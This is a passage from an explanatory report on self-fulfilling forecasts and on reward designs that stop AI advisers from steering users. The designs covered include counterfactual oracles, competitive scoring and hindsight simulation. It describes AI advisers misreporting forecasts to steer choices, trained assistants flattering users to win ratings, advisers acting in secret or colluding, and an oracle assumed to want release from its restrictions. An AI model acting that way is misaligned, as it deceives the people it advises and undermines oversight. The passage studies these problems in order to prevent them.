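The 3.84 is the chi-squared threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the pass rates are 60% and 80%, the formula gives about 40 students per group. If they are 69% and 71%, it gives about 4,000. But with *N* people per group, the average result only just reaches the threshold, so about half of such tests would miss the effect. With twice as many people per group, about 80% of tests would detect it. *Actions Have Consequences* calls the cases in which a given budget is too small to find an effect "regions of indistinguishability". If the effect is subtle and the test is costly or unethical, it may be wrong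 to deploy a prediction model at all, unless some other method can detect its influence.

Most of the evidence for the method comes from ordinary datasets to which the researchers added artificial influence. They found only one suitable set of real data, from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Treating the position as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome, they detected an effect in the men's section (*p* = 0.014) but not in the women's (*p* = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that they detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. An item's position isn't really a prediction, so the result shows that the test can run on real data, not that forecasts influence shoppers.

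The method can miss influence when opposite effects cancel out. If "you will fail" frightens half of the students into working and makes the other half give up, the test's two groups may have the same pass rate, and the test will detect no influence. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one. The basic version also doesn't account for the wait for outcomes, which for a study adviser could last until the end of term.

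A college that didn't want to tell strong students they would fail could change the forecasts by less. It could take students whom the adviser gives a 70% chance of passing and tell half of them 65% and the other half 75%. If 69% of the first group pass and 71% of the second, each point added to the forecast raises the real chance by 0.2 points. That slope determines how much an adviser with a quadratic score can gain by exaggerating. But measuring it would take about 4,000 students per group even on the optimistic estimate, so this test is practical only for an adviser with a great many users.

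### An "AI" that predicted nothing

A system with no foresight can still build up a better record. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,305 people, based on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The prediction is fixed before she chooses, and she doesn't know what it is. Taking both boxes therefore always pays a dollar more than taking only box B, but someone who thinks the AI can foresee her choice may prefer to take only box B.

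In the second experiment, 15.3% of participants took only box B when a random generator decided its contents, compared with 42% to 45% when they believed an AI had made a prediction. The AI didn't predict anything in any of the experiments, so the difference came from participants' belief that it had.

In the fourth experiment, 201 participants played five rounds and learned after each one what the "AI" had predicted and what they had earned. The prediction was always "box B only" for 100 of them and always "both boxes" for the other 101. Yet the share of choices that matched the prediction rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. Naito and Shirado say this pattern is consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, and warn that people who look only at outcomes might conclude that the AI is good at predicting.

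But the two groups behaved differently. The table shows the matches in the last round, with the first group's figure calculated from the overall rate.

| Fixed prediction | Pay for box B only | Pay for both boxes | Choices that matched in the last round | Same choice with a random generator, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box B only | $3 | $4 | About 49% | 15% |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1 | About 69% | 85% |

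All of the rise came from people in the second group, who increasingly took both boxes. Ordinary learning from the payoffs could explain that, since someone who takes only box B and gets nothing has a good reason to take both next time, whatever she thinks of AI. In the first group, people who took only box B got $3 each time, so they had less reason to change, and their behaviour stayed about the same. If faith in the predictions had caused the rise, one would expect matches to increase in both groups.

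The experiment can't settle this because it had no group that played five rounds without an AI. Naito and Shirado left out a random generator because, they argued, it couldn't keep making the same prediction about a participant without deceiving her. They could instead have told a third group that the contents of box B would stay the same throughout, and let them find out what it held. If those who found it empty had switched to both boxes just as quickly, the payoffs would be enough to explain the rise.

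On the causal definition, the "both boxes" prediction was self-fulfilling even if the payoffs explain everything, because it caused box B to be empty and people learned from the empty box to take both. But in that case it would have worked by changing what people stood to gain rather than how they thought, as a high interest rate does when it causes a borrower to default.

Payoffs can't explain everything people did. In the last round, 30.6% of the second group still took only box B, even though it had been empty in the previous four rounds. This was twice the share in the random-generator groups, who played only once. People's average belief in the AI's accuracy hardly moved from 57.6%. In the regression results, however, belief rose by about one point a round in the group whose choices increasingly matched the prediction, and fell by slightly more in the other group.

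If the random-generator groups stand in for a sealed forecast, the label made the prediction "box B only" come true 34 points more often in the last round and "both boxes" 15 points less often. Averaged over the two groups, foresight is zero and influence is about nine points. The comparison is rough because it compares the fifth round of one experiment with the only round of another, but it shows how large effects in opposite directions can partly cancel out in an average.

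### Stock tips that wore off

Financial markets offer a different kind of test, because a price that rises can fall again. In 1988 *The Wall Street Journal* started a monthly contest in its "Dartboard" column. Four experts each picked a share, four amateurs threw darts at a list of shares, and the column later reported the results. It rewarded experts for forecasts that came true by inviting back those whose picks did best, and publishing a forecast could itself make readers buy the share.

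If readers' buying pushes up the price of a share that is worth no more than before, the rise should reverse once the buying stops, but it should last if the expert has noticed something that other investors had missed.

In *The "Dartboard" Column*, Barber and Loeffler (1993) measured the abnormal returns on experts' published stock picks, meaning the part of a share's return that its normal relationship to the market doesn't explain. The picks had an average abnormal return of 4% over the two days after publication, nearly twice what earlier research on analysts' recommendations had found, and trading volume doubled. Part of the gain disappeared within 25 trading days. Barber and Loeffler concluded that the rise reflected both naive buying and real information.

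Picks made by throwing darts are a useful comparison for expert picks. *The Performance of Stocks* (Liang, Ramchander and Sharma, 1995) compares 120 expert picks with 120 dart picks.

| Period, starting on publication day | Experts' picks | Dart picks |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | +3.66% | −0.26% |
| About one month | +0.89% | +0.76% |
| About six months | −9.22% | +0.12% |

Appearing in the column didn't raise the prices of the dart picks, so readers were responding to the experts' endorsement. After a month the experts' advantage had nearly gone. But the one-month estimate is uncertain enough that a true gain of 3% wouldn't be surprising, so much of the rise could have lasted.

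When buying pressure fades, a price should return to where it started, so a price 9% below that after six months is strange. Liang, Ramchander and Sharma suggest that investors overreact and then correct themselves. Liang (1999), in *Price Pressure*, found that the initial rise reversed within 15 days and that people who followed the experts lost 3.8% over six months after allowing for risk. Liang attributed the rise mainly to uninformed buyers.

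The apparent reversal may also come from the benchmark. Abnormal returns are measured against an estimate of how each share normally behaves, which Liang, Ramchander and Sharma based on trading before publication. If experts tend to pick shares that have recently done unusually well, that estimate will be too high, and ordinary performance afterwards will look like a fall. Albert and Smaby (1996), in *Market response to analyst recommendations in the “dartboard” column*, used the period after publication instead. They found a similar jump on the day but no significant reversal. This fits the view that the experts had real information, although Albert and Smaby couldn't rule out buying pressure.

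The jump on publication day is well established, but the estimate of how much of it was influence depends on the choice of benchmark. The method also works only if the influence wears off. It wouldn't work for Merton's bank, which failed after a rumour and wouldn't reopen when people stopped believing it, or for a student's grade, which stays on her record after the reminders stop.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

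Apparent influence is sometimes mostly foresight. Online shops often count every click on a recommendation as caused by it, which leads to estimates that recommendations generate 10% to 30% of a site's activity. But someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, studied 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages over nine months. They looked for products that suddenly became popular while direct visits to the items recommended beside them stayed steady. For example, a television appearance might send many people to one book's page without making anyone search for the book recommended beside it. If clicks on the recommendation then rise, the recommendation must have caused the extra clicks.

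Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations. One day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The 1,000 extra visits produced 30 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the recommendations cause at most 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day, and at least 9 come from people who would have found the item some other way.

The real data gave about the same result. From more than 4,000 such surges, Sharma and colleagues estimated that recommendations caused about 3 extra clicks per 100 visits, and that at least 75% of clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. They report that this matches an experiment that randomly showed or hid recommendations for 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site during a month in 2012. Recommendations there raised page views per user by 5% to 9%.

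The estimate covers only people who arrived during a surge, and they may differ from regular shoppers. If they tend to look at the one product and leave, they will click on fewer recommendations, and the estimate of the recommendations' effect will be too low. The data are from 2013 and 2014 and cover only one type of recommendation, "Customers who bought this also bought".

A recommender that earned a point for every click would get full credit for the 9 in 12 clicks that it predicted but did not cause. Those clicks still save shoppers from searching. But counting clicks would overstate how much the recommender changes what people look at, just as an adviser's 80% record can overstate how well it forecasts.

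### Where the tests fall short

Sealing works for forecasts of things that will happen anyway, such as a student's result in a course she is already taking. It can't show the value of a recommendation that nobody followed. If the adviser recommends statistics in a sealed message and the student takes logic, nobody learns how she would have done in statistics. A few students will choose the recommended course without seeing the message, but they are probably keener on it than the rest. To judge recommendations, the college has to deliver them to a random half of the students and compare how well off the two halves end up, as well as how often their choices match the recommendations.

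People also affect each other. A student whose warning the college has sealed may hear about a friend's warning and start to worry. If the college has few tutors, warned students may take tutoring places she would otherwise have had, making warnings seem to help more than they do. The college could reduce both problems by sealing forecasts for whole courses or campuses instead of individual students, but it would then have far fewer groups to compare. A newspaper that forecasts a bank run cannot do this, because all the depositors share one bank.

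The hardest case is an adviser that influences outcomes without telling anyone anything. In Shmueli and Tafti's ride-sharing scenario, the drivers never saw their risk scores, so sealing the scores would have changed nothing. Similarly, if a study adviser declines a student's work shifts, its forecast may be 80% accurate whether or not she hears it. The simple subtraction would then count all of that accuracy as foresight.

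The college therefore has to vary what the adviser can do as well as what it can say. Suppose its forecasts are right 60% of the time when the college seals them and blocks the adviser's access to calendars and messages, 65% when students hear the forecasts but the access stays blocked, and 80% when students hear them and the adviser has access. Five points of the 20-point increase then come from students hearing the forecasts, and 15 from the adviser's actions or from the two together. An agent that forecasts its own success needs a stricter test, because it can still act to fulfil a forecast that is hidden from the user. One copy of the agent could make the forecast without passing it to the copy that does the work, and the college or developer could then compare the results with those of a single copy that does both.

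Withholding good advice can also harm people. In Hudson's intensive-care example, sealing the warnings for 100 high-risk patients would lead to about 70 more deaths. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) says that withholding risk scores must not expose patients to an unacceptable risk of harm, and must respect their autonomy and treat them justly. It also says that when hospitals have no record of how doctors responded to the scores, a hold-out set may be the only viable way to update a model whose predictions affect outcomes.

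*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* goes further and argues that it is often unethical not to have a hold-out set, because only the people in the set go without accurate scores, whereas the alternatives make the scores inaccurate for everybody.

Sample-size calculations give this argument some support. Suppose a warning raises the pass rate of weak students from 20% to 70%. If we double the result of the formula above, about 15 students in each group would be enough to detect the effect, and withholding the warning would mean seven or eight fewer passes. If a warning raises the pass rate only from 69% to 71%, the college would need about 8,000 students in each group, and withholding it would mean about 160 fewer passes. A college can therefore detect large benefits quickly and then stop withholding the advice. Some students would still fail because they weren't warned, so the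 college would need their consent or would have to restrict sealing to forecasts that matter less.

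## Rewards that do not pay for steering

A college that seals some of its adviser's forecasts to measure influence can also remove the reward for influence by paying the adviser only for the sealed forecasts. A student can't react to a forecast she never sees, so the chance *q* stays the same whatever *p* the adviser reports.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, work this idea out for an "oracle", an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. They assume the worst about it, namely that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from its restrictions. Their "counterfactual oracle" works in four steps:

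1. Somebody asks about a quantity that can be measured later, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle answers.
2. With a small probability, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everybody.
3. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.
4. If the answer is not hidden, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read what it said.

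The oracle's reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *S* scores the answer *o* against the true value *F*, and *I* is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. Manipulating readers earns the oracle nothing, because its reward is already set to zero by the time anyone reads the answer. Its best answer is therefore the value it expects if nobody reads the answer.

The suggestible student's chance of passing is 0.06 + 0.9*p* once she hears a forecast of *p*. Suppose it is 60% if she hears no forecast.

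| Forecast | Expected quadratic score if she hears it | Expected quadratic score if the college seals it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.92 | 0.20 |

The adviser must not know in advance which forecasts the college will seal. If it knew that a student would read a particular forecast, it would earn 0 for that forecast whatever it said, and would have no reason to be accurate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was hidden, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When it was public, a company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public predictions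 did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the prediction. The self-consistent prediction for that company, which would have come true if made public, was 10.5, so a prediction of 6 would have misled an investor who wanted to know its actual profit.

This gap is useful for warnings. The intensive-care adviser can forecast a 90% chance of death, the doctors can act on it, and the adviser loses no reward when the patient lives. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prevent themselves from coming true.

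The design requires the college to actually withhold some answers. If it seals one forecast in 100, it needs 100,000 forecasts to get 1,000 that it can score, and 1,000 students go without advice. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model that the system uses to work out its answer. Everyone then gets an answer, but the forecast's accuracy depends on how well the model predicts what people do when they hear nothing.

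Forecasts are also hard to withhold. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an oracle's answer is erased, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer. A college that seals its own adviser's forecast can't stop a student from asking another chatbot.

An oracle learns to answer a question about the effect of a choice, such as "Will this treatment work?", only if somebody gives the treatment in the cases where the answer is hidden. For the same reason, the college can't judge a sealed recommendation that nobody followed.

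Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the oracle affects the world only through its answers. An adviser with other powers, such as a study adviser that can decline work shifts, can make a sealed forecast come true as easily as a public one. Even without such powers, an honest forecast influences the people who read it. For example, a truthful report that a bank is in trouble can start a run. The design does not prevent this influence, but it removes the adviser's reason to choose its words for their effect.

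When nobody can withhold the answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest limiting the oracle to a short list of safe ones. This doesn't stop an answer from fulfilling itself, so they recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same once people have heard it. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

### Scoring a forecast for each choice

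An adviser can give a student a forecast for each choice she might make. The college then scores the forecast for the choice she makes. This removes the adviser's gain from announcing a forecast because of the effect it will have, provided that the forecasts affect her result only through her choice.

The adviser still has an incentive to influence the choice itself, which it can do by misreporting an option that the user then avoids. Othman and Sandholm showed that no symmetric score can remove this incentive for a lone adviser.

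Boeken and colleagues show that the adviser may even gain by misreporting the chance of success for the option the user takes. Suppose a student who likes a challenge takes logic only if her forecast chance of passing it is below 85%, and otherwise takes statistics. Her real chances are 90% in logic and 50% in statistics. Honest forecasts send her to statistics and give the adviser an expected quadratic score of 0.50. If the adviser says 84% for logic, she takes logic and the adviser's expected score rises to 0.81, even though the logic forecast is wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honest forecasts when people can make decisions in any way they like, and discuss two repairs.

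One is to charge the adviser only for its error. The quadratic score rewards predictability as well as accuracy, and the college can take the reward for predictability out. It does so by grouping students who received the same forecast and made the same choice. For each group, it calculates

estimated error = (pass rate − forecast)² − pass rate × (1 − pass rate) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of students. The last part allows for luck in a small group. If 20 students hear "50%" and 12 of them pass, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.0126, or about zero, so the college has no evidence that the forecast was wrong. Had the forecast been 80%, the estimated error would have been 0.027.

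An honest forecast now has an expected penalty of zero on easy and hard courses alike, so the adviser neither gains nor loses by sending students to the easy ones. A false forecast for the course that nobody takes still goes unpenalized, and a newspaper could still print the self-consistent 90% forecast that ruins the bank. Single-number forecasts can also remain harmful. In the intensive-care example, a forecast of 70% misses the real death rate by 20 points, but any forecast that would get the patients their extra care would miss by more.

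The other repair makes the user's choice partly random. The college divides the adviser's score by the probability of the choice the student made, so the score for a choice she makes one time in ten is multiplied by ten. Suppose her chance of success is 50% in statistics and 25% in logic. With honest forecasts, the expected weighted score is 0.50 + 0.625 = 1.125, however likely she is to take either course. If the adviser falsely says 20% for statistics, the total falls to 0.945, even if the forecast steers her away from the course.

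The student must sometimes accept a worse course, and somebody has to know the exact probabilities. Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues find that the adviser has a strict reason to be honest about every option only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to choosing something terrible at random, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

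### Paying in proportion to the user's gain

Chen and colleagues also consider asking an expert only to recommend an action. The natural payment is then a share of the user's payoff from that action. This is a value reward, so an adviser paid this way would recommend the harder course B over the easy course A.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, study someone who hires experts but never learns what information they could get or what it costs them. The paper looks for the payment that minimises her worst-case regret, which is how far she falls short of the best possible result. Hudson summarises the solution as letting the expert choose the action and paying in proportion to the resulting benefit.

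The share gives the adviser no reason to forecast honestly. An adviser that tells the student she has a 99% chance of passing B earns the same as one that truthfully says 50%, because she takes B either way. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payments would get an expert to reveal both the best action and an honest forecast of its result. One answer, from Boeken and colleagues, is to add an accuracy bonus smaller than the difference in value between any two options.

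Suppose the college rates outcomes from 0 to 1, with a pass in B worth 1 and a pass in A worth 0.2. On average, B is worth 0.50 and A 0.19, a difference of 0.31. On an accuracy score that also runs from 0 to 1, an honest adviser averages 0.75 for B and about 0.95 for A.

| Weight on accuracy | Reward for recommending B | Reward for recommending A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
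| 2 | 2.00 | 2.10 |

With a weight of 0.2, the adviser recommends B and does best by forecasting it honestly, but a weight of 2 makes the adviser prefer the safe course again. The college must know roughly how much is at stake in the choice before setting the weight.

Payment by benefit also requires a measure of benefit, and the adviser can gain by influencing whatever is measured. Suppose the college asks students at the end of term to rate how valuable their course was, from 0 to 10. If the adviser can persuade students who pass A to rate it 10 instead of 2, recommending A brings an average rating of 9.5, while recommending B brings only 5. Hudson points out that payment by benefit can fail when the outcome changes what the user wants or her ability to report it. The running coach whose messages turned an occasional runner into an enthusiast would be rewarded for her new enthusiasm.

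Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a better measure for a similar case, in which an oracle recommends a research project. The funder can also fund another project picked at random and reward the oracle for how much better its own choice did. A college could likewise compare students who took the recommended course with students assigned at random to another suitable one. The adviser would then get no reward for advising students who would do well in any suitable course.

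Even a perfect measure of benefit would not make the adviser honest with the user. The doctor who exaggerates his patient's chance of walking to get her to exercise daily raises both that chance and the benefit to her, so he would score higher under a value reward. He isn't steering, because he isn't trying to make his forecast come true, but he is still deceiving her.

### Scoring advisers against each other

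Hudson's remedy needs no measure of benefit. The college asks two or more advisers for a forecast for each course, the student picks a course, and each adviser's score depends on how it did compared with its rivals:

adviser's score = its own quadratic score − the average quadratic score of the other advisers,

both for the course that she takes. The scores always add up to zero. A course with a predictable result raises every adviser's quadratic score by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the gain.

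The student takes the more hopeful of the two advisers' forecasts for each course, then picks the course that looks best. Suppose she has a 50% chance of passing statistics and a 25% chance of passing logic, and both advisers know this and report her chance in logic honestly.

| What the advisers say about statistics | Course she takes | Score of adviser 1 | Score of adviser 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
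| Both say 50% | Statistics | 0 | 0 |
| Adviser 1 says 20%, adviser 2 says 50% | Statistics | −0.18 | +0.18 |
| Both say 20% | Logic | 0 | 0 |

With one adviser, the adviser gained by understating the chances in statistics. With two, an adviser that lies alone loses, and if both lie, either can gain 0.18 by telling the truth. Exaggerating the chances in a bad course also fails. If adviser 1 claims an 80% chance in logic, the student takes logic and adviser 1 scores about 0.6 below its honest rival. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the user takes the best option and every adviser forecasts it honestly. The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true chances.

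Hudson also proves that among symmetric scores, only this kind of competition works, and concludes that an incentive for honesty is unlikely to appear by accident. The guarantee covers only the option the user takes. Advisers have no reason to lie about the others, though, and a rival could gain by correcting a very large lie. To extend the guarantee to other options, the user can choose at random among those she would be willing to take.

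An adviser can influence what a person does when the options are vague. In Hudson's example, somebody chooses between restaurants without saying what he would order, and an adviser can get him to order something cheap by forecasting that he won't enjoy his meal. He can prevent this by listing every dish at every restaurant as a separate option. If the list is long, he can repeatedly split it in half and ask which half leads to the better result. With 1,024 dishes, this takes ten rounds.

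The toy experiments described earlier also tested the competitive score. Hudson trained a network against a frozen copy of itself, which makes identical forecasts, so the two get the same score whatever the decision. The network therefore gains nothing by changing the decision, but it can still beat the copy by forecasting more accurately. In another version, Hudson got two slightly different forecasts from the same network by using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

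Both versions improved their forecasts for all eight actions throughout training, and the decision-maker's results kept rising. Neither happened without competition. Hudson then tried to train steering out of networks that had already learned it. The dropout version removed it faster and more fully than blocking the influence during training, and gave the decision-maker better results. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecast gains when the decision-maker picks the action in dispute. The pattern held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two forecasts or trained the network on past data first. The decision-makers were simulated, though, and Hudson says the next step is to test on real data.

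Collusion is the obvious worry. Two advisers can't both raise their scores by lying, because the scores add up to zero, but neither loses anything if they tell the same lie. The student in the last row of the table is protected only because either adviser would gain by abandoning the shared lie. Hudson's frozen copy couldn't coordinate with the network being trained. Two separate systems built from the same model might share a tendency to give the same false forecast, and a company that supplies both and wants students to choose logic could train them to do so. In Hudson's 2024 version of the work, cooperation can also help. If the student averages the forecasts of three or more advisers, one honest adviser may be unable to change her choice, but several acting together can expose a false forecast and gain by doing so.

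Unequal knowledge is a more likely problem. Suppose the student averages two forecasts, and adviser 2 knows so little about logic that it always says 50%. If adviser 1 reports honestly, the averages are 50% for statistics and 37.5% for logic, so she takes statistics and both advisers score 0. If adviser 1 instead says 20% for statistics, that average falls to 35%. She then takes logic, and adviser 1 scores 0.125 because it knows logic better than adviser 2 does. Using the higher forecast for each subject instead of the average would prevent this lie, but then an ignorant adviser who said 60% for logic would lead her to take it by mistake.

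An adviser can also come to know more than its rival by acting in secret. In the example with the clashing shifts, it could decline the shifts, forecast 90%, and score 0.18 better than a rival that still forecasts 60%. So the advisers need the same information, and neither should be able to change the student's circumstances without the other knowing.

### Judging advice by simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues' shopping, restaurant and course advisers learned to raise people's hopes because people rated them before seeing any results. In their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated user talks to the adviser and makes a choice. Another language model, acting as a "world model", then simulates what follows, for instance whether the chosen television really has 8K resolution. The user rates the adviser only after seeing this outcome.

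The simulated consequences do not depend on what the adviser claimed. If it says that a television has 8K resolution but the specification lists 4K, the user finds out and gives a lower rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model makes mistakes, because its mistakes do not depend on what the adviser says.

They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons between conversations in each of the three settings. The larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the users and served as the world model. The Llama-2 shopping assistant trained with an ordinary reinforcement learning method had these results on the usefulness score described earlier, which runs from −1 to 1.

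| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Rating after simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with the assistant's own small model simulating the consequences | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Usefulness rose steadily during training on simulated hindsight. This training also improved the restaurant and course advisers based on Llama-3. When a customer wanted 8K resolution, the assistant trained with hindsight told them that none of the options had it.

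In the experiment with 200 people, half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained with hindsight.

| | Immediate ratings | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after deciding (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customer ratings collected at the checkout would have shown almost no difference between the two assistants. Because the task was so stylised, we can learn little from the results about advice whose effects take years to appear. Liang and colleagues accept that decisions with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

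This reward depends on how satisfied the user is with the outcome, not on whether the outcome matches the advice. An adviser that recommends buying nothing can therefore get a good rating. The adviser's charm can still affect the rating, because the user remembers the conversation when she gives it.

Independence from the adviser's words also doesn't protect against every error in the simulation. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that everybody will pass course C and love it. The adviser can't cause that error, but training will reward it for recommending C to everybody. The simulation rewards help such as reminders only if the world model accurately predicts their effects. Fitting the model to past students' reactions brings back the difficulty that Kenton and colleagues found with predicted clicks.

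### The five designs compared

| Design | What it needs | Steering that remains | Does it handle warnings? | Does it handle advice that is hard to confirm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only sealed forecasts | Real occasions when nobody hears the answer, and an outcome that can be checked | Acting on the user's circumstances | Yes, but some people go unwarned | For forecasts, yes; it can't judge a recommendation that nobody saw |
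| Score the forecast for the choice made | Clearly defined choices that carry all of the forecast's influence | Lying about the options not taken | Yes, if the forecast for the untaken option is honest | Not with ordinary scores; charging only for error removes the penalty for hard courses |
| Pay a share of the user's gain | A measure of the gain, soon enough to train on | Influencing the measure or what the user wants | Yes, because a harm avoided counts as a gain | Yes, if the measure captures what a hard course is worth |
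| Score advisers against each other | At least two advisers with the same knowledge | Collusion, and secret changes that rivals don't know about | Yes, with a forecast for each response | Yes, because a hard course lowers every adviser's score equally |
| Rate advice after simulated consequences | A world model that is accurate about the options and about people's responses | Charming the rater, and exploiting errors in the simulation | Yes, if the simulated user can act on them | Yes, if the simulation runs long enough to show the benefit |
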